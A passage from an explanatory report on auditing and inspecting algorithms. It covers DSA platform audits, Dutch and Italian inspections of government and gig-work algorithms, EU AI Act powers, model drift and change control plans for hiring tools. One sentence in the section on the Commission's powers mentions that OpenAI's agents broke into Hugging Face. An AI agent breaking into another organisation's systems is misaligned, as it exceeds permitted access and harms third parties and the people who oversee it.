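Published figures are hard to verify too. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) found significant problems with how auditors had verified 19 services' transparency data. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* treats the first reports as a step forward, since platforms had never before had to publish so much about how they work. Both assessments are reasonable, because users can learn more from a flawed report than from none but shouldn't rely on every figure in it.

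### Where the Commission found fault

The Commission enforces the DSA against these platforms, so its decisions are a rough test of the auditors. If the Commission finds that a platform breached a duty, an auditor who examined the same duty should ideally have reported a problem.

| Platform and duty | The Commission's position | The auditors' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| X: advertising archive, access to public data for researchers, misleading "verified" badge | Breach, with a €120 million fine in December 2025 | Second round: no negative opinion on any duty |
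| Meta and TikTok: access to public data for researchers | Preliminary finding of a breach in October 2025 | Second round: no negative opinion on this duty for any platform |
| X: assessing and reducing systemic risks | Under investigation from December 2023, with no decision two years later | First round: negative on parts of both duties. Second round: no conclusion |
| TikTok: assessing a new rewards feature before launch | Investigation in 2024, after which TikTok withdrew the feature in the EU | First round: no conclusion on systemic risks |

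The auditors did badly on this test, mostly because they gave no opinion. Many belong to the European Contact Group, an industry group that often advises its members not to judge compliance with a duty the Commission is already investigating. The group argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. As a result, the public gets no independent opinion on the duties where there is most reason to suspect a breach.

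FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, was the exception, finding that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never gave it to FTI. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but limiting their reach. FTI objected that X treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk, when it could also increase risk.

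X rejected FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently. It hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO followed the industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Only one other platform out of 19 changed its auditor between the rounds, and X was the only one whose auditor had given a negative opinion on systemic risks. X may have had other reasons for the change, and changing auditors is legal and can protect independence.

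The Commission had opened its investigation of X almost a year before the first audit reports came out, so FTI's opinion doesn't show that an auditor can discover a breach before the regulator does. By January 2026 the Commission had opened only 15 investigations under the DSA and closed three of them, one with a fine and two after platforms made binding commitments. Those cases can't show how often auditors are wrong about the many duties that the Commission hasn't investigated.

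### What a legal duty to audit changes

Compulsory audits reach companies that would never have volunteered, provided someone other than the companies decides which of them the law covers. The Commission's list of covered companies made it easy to see who had failed to publish an audit, while New York let employers decide whether the law applied to them. A city could copy the EU's approach by requiring every employer above a certain size to register its hiring software and state how recruiters use it, even if the employer believes it needs no audit. A false statement would then be a violation that an inspector could prove.

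Such a register would not make the audits accurate. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies that the city had, they found problems the city had missed, but they didn't recalculate the impact ratios from applicants' records. No one has systematically repeated the platforms' audits either. A fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% could mean that platforms improved, that auditors became more lenient, or that platforms learned what auditors want to see. Repeating a random sample of audits, as in Gujarat, would help distinguish between these explanations.

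It is not yet possible to tell whether either law has made people better off. To find out whether New York's audits reduced discrimination, researchers would need selection rates from before July 2023 and from employers that never published an audit. New York's law doesn't require anyone to collect those figures.

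## What public inspectors of algorithms have done so far

New York's employers and Europe's largest platforms hire private firms for their audits. Public bodies have also examined algorithms, using legal powers that no private auditor has. None has authority over every kind of algorithm, but several European offices do part of an algorithm inspector's work. The most detailed published findings come from two older institutions, the Dutch national auditor and the Italian data protection authority.

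### The offices closest to an algorithm inspector

Since January 2023, a unit within the Dutch data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms. The government gave it €1 million for the first year and planned to raise this to €3.6 million by 2026. The unit looks for risks that affect several sectors, publishes regular reports on them, and helps other regulators agree on how to interpret the rules. It has no inspection powers of its own. If the unit suspected that a hiring tool was unlawful, the authority's investigators could examine the tool under the GDPR, but they would have to find a breach of data protection law.

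France has a shared technical unit called PEReN, a centre of expertise for digital regulation, which the government created by decree in August 2020. Its staff of about 20, many of them data scientists, work for other regulators and rely on those regulators' legal powers. A 2021 law lets PEReN collect publicly accessible data from platforms for research, but PEReN can't demand a company's internal records for itself.

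The European Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville in 2023, with a planned team of about 30, to help it enforce the Digital Services Act. The centre's scientists and engineers analyse what platforms submit and test their recommendation systems, while the Commission decides what to demand from platforms and whether to fine them.

Spain and Germany chose different ways of enforcing the AI Act. Spain created a separate agency, AESIA, by royal decree in August 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, and the agency's statute gives it inspection and enforcement functions. Germany's 2026 implementing law instead gives the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulated telecommunications, energy, post and railways. Existing sector authorities, such as the financial regulator, remain responsible for their own sectors, with technical support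 from the Federal Network Agency. This arrangement is close to what the Data Ethics Commission had recommended. Neither country's office can enforce the Act's duties for hiring tools until those duties begin in December 2027.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy. It can demand information from ministries, but it can't fine them or order them to make changes. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it chose algorithms from nine organisations, looking for those with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use.

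The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court had written one in 2021 after consulting many public organisations. The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst*, lists 12 main elements in four groups:

- **Governance:** clear responsibilities, a record of how the organisation weighed the risks, agreements with suppliers, and monitoring.
- **Model and data:** safeguards against bias in the model and in the data.
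- **Privacy:** a data protection impact assessment, a privacy policy, and no more personal data than the task needs.
- **IT management:** control over who has access, a record of changes, and backups.

*Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by Court staff members van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, explains how the auditors grade an algorithm. They read documents and interview staff, then rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. If a safeguard is ineffective, they first rate the remaining risk as high, but can lower that rating if the context or another measure reduces the risk. An algorithm fails if the remaining risk is high on even one main element.

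Three of the nine government algorithms audited by the Netherlands Court of Audit met basic requirements. The table combines the Court's full report with its English summary, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to the right address | Passed | |
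| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments | Passed | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses applications for COVID-19 business support | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Awards housing benefit | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed | Weak IT controls |
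| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed | No check for bias, no privacy assessment |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed | Unclear agreements with the supplier |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photos | Failed | Could not check the supplier's algorithm, no privacy assessment |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone without authorisation could have altered a rule that affected thousands of pensions.

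The passport photo case is the closest to hiring. The identity office had outsourced the algorithm under a contract with no clear agreements about it, so the office couldn't check whether the software still worked or whether it rejected photos of some groups more often than others. An employer that buys a hiring tool without a right to test it would have the same problem.

The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple. The one at the driver testing office is a decision tree, and the other two exchange data between organisations. The audit shows that a government body can meet the requirements with simple software, but it does not show that one could do so with a large trained model.

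The audit also found a lack of evidence that algorithms were fair more often than it found unfair algorithms. Most of the organisations did not check for bias, so the auditors couldn't rule out that some of the algorithms disadvantaged particular groups.

The Court audited only algorithms in current use, which excluded some of the most troubling ones. It had first selected a tax administration model that chose which benefit applications officials should check by hand. The administration stopped using that model in July 2020 because it did not meet the GDPR's requirements, and the data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. An inspector who looks only at systems in use can't establish what happened to the people an earlier system harmed. The Court added that the administration needed more people to check applications after it stopped using the model.

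The responsible minister promised immediate action. The police and the migration service responded less willingly, and the Court called their reaction particularly worrying. The Court could only urge their minister to make them deal with the risks.

The Court has included AI in its annual audits since 2022. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that, after the audits, organisations made great progress in documenting how they process data. They are assessing their employer's work, but the claim is plausible because missing documents are among the easiest faults to correct. They also found one organisation trying to complete more than 50 privacy assessments with a small team, so staff shortages affect inspected organisations as well as inspectors.

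### Two inspections of Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice investigated Foodinho, the company that runs the Glovo food delivery service in Italy. Foodinho's software scores riders and assigns them orders, so it determines who gets work, much as a hiring tool does.

According to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the first investigation ended in June 2021 with a fine of €2.6 million. Foodinho gave riders with higher scores priority in booking time slots, but it hadn't told riders about the automated scoring or explained how it worked. Riders also had no adequate way to contest a decision or have a person review it. The company had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, and too many people had access to riders' data. The Garante ordered Foodinho to correct these faults and to check regularly that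 its algorithms were fair and accurate.

A Milan court annulled the fine in 2022. *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* (Resta, 2023) explains that the court thought the GDPR capped fines at 4% of worldwide turnover, and this fine was 7.29%. Those figures imply a turnover of about €36 million and a cap of about €1.4 million. But the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the correct cap was €20 million. Italy's highest court reversed the ruling and sent the case back in September 2023, more than two years after the order, with the size of the fine still in dispute.

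By then the second investigation was under way. On 1 October 2022 a Foodinho rider, Sebastian Galassi, died after a road accident during a delivery in Florence. An employee disabled his account, and the system then automatically sent him a message notifying him of the deactivation. Press reports about the message led the Garante to open a case. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) describes six days of inspections at the company's offices between December 2022 and July 2023.

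The inspectors had employees log in to the live system and show them what it could do. They also asked for explanations and received the formula for the riders' "excellence score". In Florence, 45% of the score depended on the number of orders a rider had delivered, 33% on customers' ratings, 17% on working at the busiest times and 5% on turning up for booked slots. The software rescaled each part so that the lowest value in the city became 0 and the highest became 5. If customers' ratings of riders ranged from 4 to 5, a rider rated 4 would get 0 for that part of the score.

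The visits also showed why an inspector needs access to both the software and the people who use it. The system listed "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" as possible reasons for blocking an account. Someone who saw only the software might have concluded that Foodinho blocked riders for poor ratings, but the company said it used neither reason in Italy. An inspector could check that answer against the records of blocked accounts.

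The inspectors also found that Foodinho's system gave riders a fixed rating and passed their data to third parties, both of which the company said it had been unaware of. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches* reports that until August 2023 the app tracked riders' locations even when it was closed. A review of the company's own documents would probably have missed practices that its managers didn't know about.

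In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million. It banned the company from processing riders' biometric data, such as the selfies it had used to verify their identity. It also ordered the company to give riders a way to contest automated decisions and to train the staff who reviewed those decisions. The staff must be free to ignore the algorithm's output. The Garante treated the 2021 case as an aggravating factor because Foodinho had not significantly changed how it processed riders' data since then.

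This time the company said it would not contest the corrective measures. It chose to pay half the fine, €2.5 million, as the order allowed. That is about €68 for each of its 36,545 active riders. The Garante gave it 90 more days to comply because the changes were technically complex.

### The 2026 dispute over riders' pay

In 2026, Foodinho was again in court in Milan over its algorithms, this time in a lawsuit about pay brought by four riders. The company's general manager for Italy said that it had deleted all its data on riders' shifts, starting in May 2025, on the instructions of its privacy officer. According to LaPresse (2026), the company therefore couldn't produce the records of shifts and incentives that the judge had requested.

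The Garante's 2024 order had required Foodinho to set lawful limits on how long it kept data. The company may have had good privacy reasons for deleting the records, but a judge who wants to know how an algorithm distributed work needs them. An inspector who orders a company to keep less data should therefore first consider which records other authorities may need, and have the company preserve those under restricted access.

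In February the company came under judicial control, a form of court supervision, because of concerns that its pay was too low for a free and dignified life. In August it applied to end the supervision and offered riders €14 an hour instead of €10. Prosecutors objected that the software would decide how much of a rider's time counted as "effective". They estimated that it would leave out an average of three hours in every ten (Vinciguerra, 2026, *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l’algoritmo*). A rider would then get €98 for ten hours of work, less than the €100 they would have earned at the old rate.

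The case shows how a company can promise a higher rate while an algorithm reduces what it pays. An inspector could largely settle the disagreement with data. If she had the shift records, she could pick several hundred working days at random and compare the hours riders were available with the hours the software counted.

In September a judge ruled that prosecutors could intervene only to guarantee minimum pay, not to decide what kind of contract riders should have, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Spazio alla contrattazione per tutelare le condizioni di lavoro* (2026). An inspector can face a similar limit because her powers extend only as far as the law she enforces.

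In another Italian case, a Rome court in March 2026 annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI in 2024. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point. The Garante had to remove its decision from its website, at least temporarily, so the public also lost access to the findings.

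### What inspectors may demand under EU law

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, relied on general data protection powers. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act give regulators powers written for AI systems and online platforms.

| | National authorities: high-risk systems | Commission: general-purpose AI models | Commission: very large platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | December 2027 for hiring tools | August 2026 | 2023 |
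| Documents and data | Technical documentation, and the data used to train and test the system | Documentation and other information needed to check compliance | Relevant information, including access to databases |
| The system itself | Tests first, source code only as a last resort | The Commission's own evaluation, through a software connection or other means, including source code | Access to algorithms, with explanations |
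| Visits | Unannounced, in person or remotely | No specific power | At the company's premises |
| Usual maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 6% of worldwide turnover |

A national authority could also buy the hiring tool under a false identity, a power that market surveillance authorities already have for ordinary products. This would make it much harder for the software company to give the inspector a special version. Equality bodies can request the documents that the Act requires, and if these don't show whether the tool discriminates, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

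Record-keeping may be the weakest point. The Act generally requires providers and employers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. A woman rejected for a job might take longer than that to learn that software scored her and find someone to investigate. By then, the employer could have lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them.

In January 2025 the European Commission used its power over platforms to order X to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of that year. It also asked for access to some of X's software connections to examine how posts spread. National authorities could issue a similar order as soon as they receive a credible complaint about a hiring tool.

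The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are the newest. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict access to them and fine their providers. Before it evaluates a model for compliance, it generally has to ask the company for information and find the answer insufficient. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate large-scale risks. If a hiring tool runs on a general-purpose model, the Commission would examine the model and a national authority would examine the tool.

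The Commission can use these powers only if it learns of a problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

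National enforcement is further behind. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025 and name one as the single point of contact. According to the European Parliament's think tank, cited in the same report, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their contact point by March 2026. Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission. On 6 August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no designated national supervisor, so people there had no national route for complaints about the rules that had just taken effect.

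### Few inspectors for many systems

Figures on capacity are incomplete, but the available ones all suggest a shortage.

| Public body | Capacity or work done | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's model evaluation unit | 36 staff | General-purpose AI models offered in the EU |
| European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency | About 30 staff planned | About 25 very large platforms and search engines |
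| PEReN | About 20 staff | Requests from several French regulators |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | 9 algorithms in its 2022 audit | At least 120 AI systems in government by 2024 |
| Garante, second Foodinho case | 6 days of visits in about seven months | One company with 36,545 active riders |

The EU AI Act is enforced by a team of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 by 2030, AI Founders reports in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). According to the same article, the present team will probably act mainly on complaints because it is too small for systematic checks. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

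The Dutch figure comes from a later survey by the Court of Audit. NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024) reported that organisations had paid little or no attention to the risks of almost half of these systems. At nine audits a year, the Court would need more than 13 years to examine 120 systems once. The true total is probably higher, because DutchNews.nl (2024) reports 84 systems at the infrastructure ministry and another 84 at the justice and asylum ministries.

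The platforms are better covered, with roughly one expert at the Seville centre for each designated service. That is possible because the law applies to so few services. Nobody could find enough experts to supervise hiring software as closely, since thousands of employers may use it, each with its own cut-off for applicants.

Inspections are also slow compared with the software. In 2022, Foodinho's system recorded 53,861 blocked accounts in Italy, or about 148 a day. Some of these were probably repeated blocks of the same rider. The second investigation took just over two years from Galassi's death to the order. At the 2022 rate, the company would have blocked accounts more than 110,000 times in that period.

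Still, the inspectors found things that private audits have often missed. The Garante learned exactly how a scoring formula worked and uncovered data transfers that the company said it didn't know about. The Dutch auditors named the organisations that failed and explained why. In both countries the inspectors chose whom to examine, and the organisations they examined could not replace them with a more lenient firm.

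The inspectors were less successful at changing behaviour. Foodinho changed little after its first fine, and the Garante did not impose a second, larger one until more than three years later. The Dutch police and migration service resisted the Court's findings. More staff would help inspectors examine more systems, but a company that expects years of appeals and a small fine has little reason to act on what they find. As in Gujarat, accurate findings probably matter most when a serious penalty is likely to follow. Inspectors will probably need to return soon after their first visit and impose a larger penalty if nothing has changed.

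## Whether a certificate stays valid when the system changes

A certificate describes a system at the time of the test, and the system may have changed a year later. This is a problem for inspectors, auditors and notified bodies. The hiring tool can stop matching its certificate if its maker or a supplier changes the model, if the mix of applicants changes, or if an employer uses it for something else.

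### How the hiring tool outgrows its certificate

Suppose an auditor certifies that the tool has an impact ratio of 0.72. Six months later, the software company retrains the model on recent applications. The new version, run on the same 1,600 people, again selects 716 of them, but now 520 are men and 196 are women, so the ratio has fallen to 0.63. The company may not notice, because it retrained the model to improve accuracy, and accuracy may well have improved.

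The ratio can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the tool selects 60% of applicants with five years' unbroken employment and 20% of everyone else. In the original pool, 750 of the 1,000 men and 240 of the 600 women have an unbroken record, so the tool selects the usual 500 men and 216 women. The employer then advertises on a website for parents returning to work and attracts 400 more women, of whom 40 have an unbroken record. Another employer starts with the original pool but recruits at a warehouse that is about to close, and attracts 300 more women, of whom 270 have an unbroken record.

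| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 216 of 600 (36%) | 0.72 |
| With the returning parents | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 312 of 1,000 (31%) | 0.62 |
| With the warehouse workers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 384 of 900 (43%) | 0.85 |

The employer that reached out to returning parents interviews 96 more women than before but has the worst ratio. An auditor who tested the tool only on the pool with the warehouse workers could truthfully certify a ratio of 0.85, and the next employer might get 0.72 from the same software.

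CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives an example of a new use. A retailer buys a tool that its maker assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Nobody tested the tool on such data, and attendance records could easily disadvantage people who have been ill or cared for children.

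### How much models drift

Engineers call a gradual change in a model's data or results "drift". Good measurements from systems in use are scarce, and the clearest come from medicine. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% after the first COVID-19 cases arrived. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since these patients were very ill, but staff had to handle far more of them. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020.

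Slower change is common too. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four standard kinds of model on historical data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. Performance got worse over time in 91% of cases. They did not test products on sale, and the 91% figure doesn't measure how much performance declined.

A supplier's update can have a larger effect. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. A hiring tool built on either model could have changed without its maker doing anything.

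According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of 950 AI devices authorised in the US were involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Faults that appear so early were probably often there from the start, so recall counts don't measure the effect of later changes to a system, although they are sometimes cited as evidence of it.

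None of these studies covers hiring, and New York's yearly audits are little help, because some employers overwrote the earlier ones.

### What counts as a substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act's definition, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

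CERRE points out that under the Commission's Blue Guide, a manufacturer doing a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change doesn't affect. It is harder to know when a new assessment is due. The table applies the definition to the hiring tool, using mostly CERRE's examples.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses the tool for promotions and adds new data and video analysis | Probably, unless the provider planned for this |
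| The employer uses it for all jobs instead of entry-level ones | Unclear, because both uses are recruitment |
| The provider retrains it on newer data of the same kind | No, if the first assessment covered this and the results stay within its limits |
| The employer changes the cut-off or the scoring weights in the settings | Unclear, because the risks can change although the code doesn't |
| A supplier replaces the language model inside the tool | Depends on what the first assessment covered and how much the results change |
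| Different people apply | No, because nobody has changed the system |

The exemption for planned changes is important because software changes often. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the European Commission's published text of Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. The hiring tool's maker might write that it will retrain the model every month on the same kind of data, and release a new version only if the ratio is at least 0.70 and accuracy has not fallen. The version with a ratio of 0.63 would then be outside the plan.

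However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed such a plan must be. A company could write "regular retraining to improve performance" and later argue that it had foreseen almost any update. Under internal control, nobody outside the company would have to approve that wording.

Small changes can also add up. If the tool's ratio fell by 0.01 with each monthly version, it would drop from 0.72 to 0.60 in a year, though no single change would look important. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' costs. A cheaper safeguard would be to compare each version with the one originally assessed instead of with last month's.

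Even a planned change to one system can affect another. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system scores patients' risk before an operation, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise the alarm afterwards. If the first system's provider recalibrates it as planned, the alarm system may become less reliable even though it has not itself been changed.

An employer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and has to carry out the new assessment. The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, then requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the employer access for testing. But few HR departments that switch on a new feature will realise they have become AI providers. CERRE also found no direct duty on employers to tell the original provider, which may be the only company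 that would recognise the problem.

### Expiry dates and monitoring

Certificates issued by notified bodies expire. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits them to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the other high-risk uses that need a certificate, such as some biometric systems. The provider can renew the certificate only after a re-assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate.

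Before the certificate expires, the provider has to tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. Under Annex VII, as the European Commission publishes it, the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it may retest the system. Without these checks, a four-year certificate would mean little for software released monthly, which would go through 48 versions in that time.

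The hiring tool has no certificate that could expire, because internal control produces a declaration instead. The company must keep the declaration up to date, but it also decides whether an update to the tool requires a new assessment.

Post-market monitoring is therefore the main safeguard for hiring tools, and it is the only one of these rules that can deal with a change in applicants. The provider must collect and review experience from the tool's use so that it can correct problems. Its monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a template due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools begin.

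Monitoring can detect a change only if there are enough applicants. Suppose an employer wants to detect a fall in women's selection rate from 42.5% to 36%, which would lower its ratio to men's rate from 0.85 to 0.72. At the usual 95% confidence and 80% power, the employer needs data on about 880 women from before the change and 880 from after it. If 50 women apply each month, collecting the later data would take almost 18 months. A provider with 300 such customers could collect it in two days, but only if the employers shared their results and the applicants' sex. Combining the figures could also hide a problem at a single employer whose applicants had changed.

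*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) calls for stronger safeguards for assessments that rely on internal checks. Monitoring raises the same concern because the provider also does it itself.

### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA has already faced this problem with medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Changes that need review generally require another submission. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. If the agency authorises a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again.

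A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their effects. It does not allow new uses, unrestricted replacement of the model, or uncontrolled learning, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. Its developers tested it on patients who were not in the training data and checked that it did not perform meaningfully worse than the old version for particular subgroups. A similar plan for the hiring tool could set limits for accuracy and for each group's selection rate, but the FDA would not review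 it.

Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the researchers called the low use a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and could not identify the reasons for it. For 72% of the plans, public information covered all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users.

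Use of predetermined change control plans is growing in radiology, where 22 of the 34 AI devices with plans received clearance in 2025. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the public summaries mention neither continuous monitoring nor a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both. Hospitals can learn from the public documents what the manufacturer may change, but they can't tell whether anyone would notice a shift in the patient population.

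### Certify the maker or certify each version

One response to constant change is to certify the company instead of its product, then monitor the results. The FDA tried this in its Pre-Cert pilot. *When Medical Devices Have a Mind of Their Own* (Boubker, 2022) describes the pilot as evaluating an organisation's "culture of quality" and its commitment to monitoring. The pilot ended in 2022, when the agency concluded that such a system would need new legislation. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates also apply to the organisation instead of its product.

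The stricter response is to certify one version and forbid any change that the certifier hasn't approved.

| | Certify the maker and monitor the tool | Certify each version |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Continuous data from employers, and people to review it | An assessment and a delay for every release |
| What it can catch | Changes in applicants, cut-offs and results | A faulty model before it rejects anyone |
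| What it misses | Harm that occurs before the data reveal it, especially to small groups | Changes in applicants, cut-offs and uses |

The Commission's upper estimate for verification is €7,500 per assessment, so assessing twelve releases a year would cost €90,000. For a company that sells to 300 employers, that is €300 per employer, which most could afford. Delay in approving a release could do more damage. If a new version would raise women's selection rate from 36% to 40%, approval takes three months, and 50 women a month apply to each employer, the old version would reject about 1,800 more women in that time than the new one would have.

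A company that could update immediately would avoid that delay, but it could also release the version with a ratio of 0.63, which would select about 500 fewer women in the first month.

CERRE warns that a strict reading of "substantial modification" would discourage companies from improving their systems. Its members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from fewer assessments. But the example of the 1,800 women shows that delay can harm applicants too.

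Regulators could also limit monitoring to the systems that need it most. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) proposes extra surveillance only for AI medical devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Predictability is a poor test for hiring tools, because a completely predictable rule can still be unlawful, as the diploma requirement in *Griggs* was.

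The hiring tool's maker could combine both approaches with two fairly cheap checks. Before each release, it would run the new version on the original 1,600 applications. Because the applicants are the same, any change in the ratio would have to come from the software. Every three months, it would also run the certified version on new applicants at the same cut-off. Any change beyond chance would then have to come from the applicants. An outside assessor would step in only if either ratio crossed an agreed limit. She should keep the original applications, under privacy safeguards, so that the company can't tune the model to them. Neither check would show whether an employer had started using the tool for promotions, so someone would still have to ask employers how they use it.
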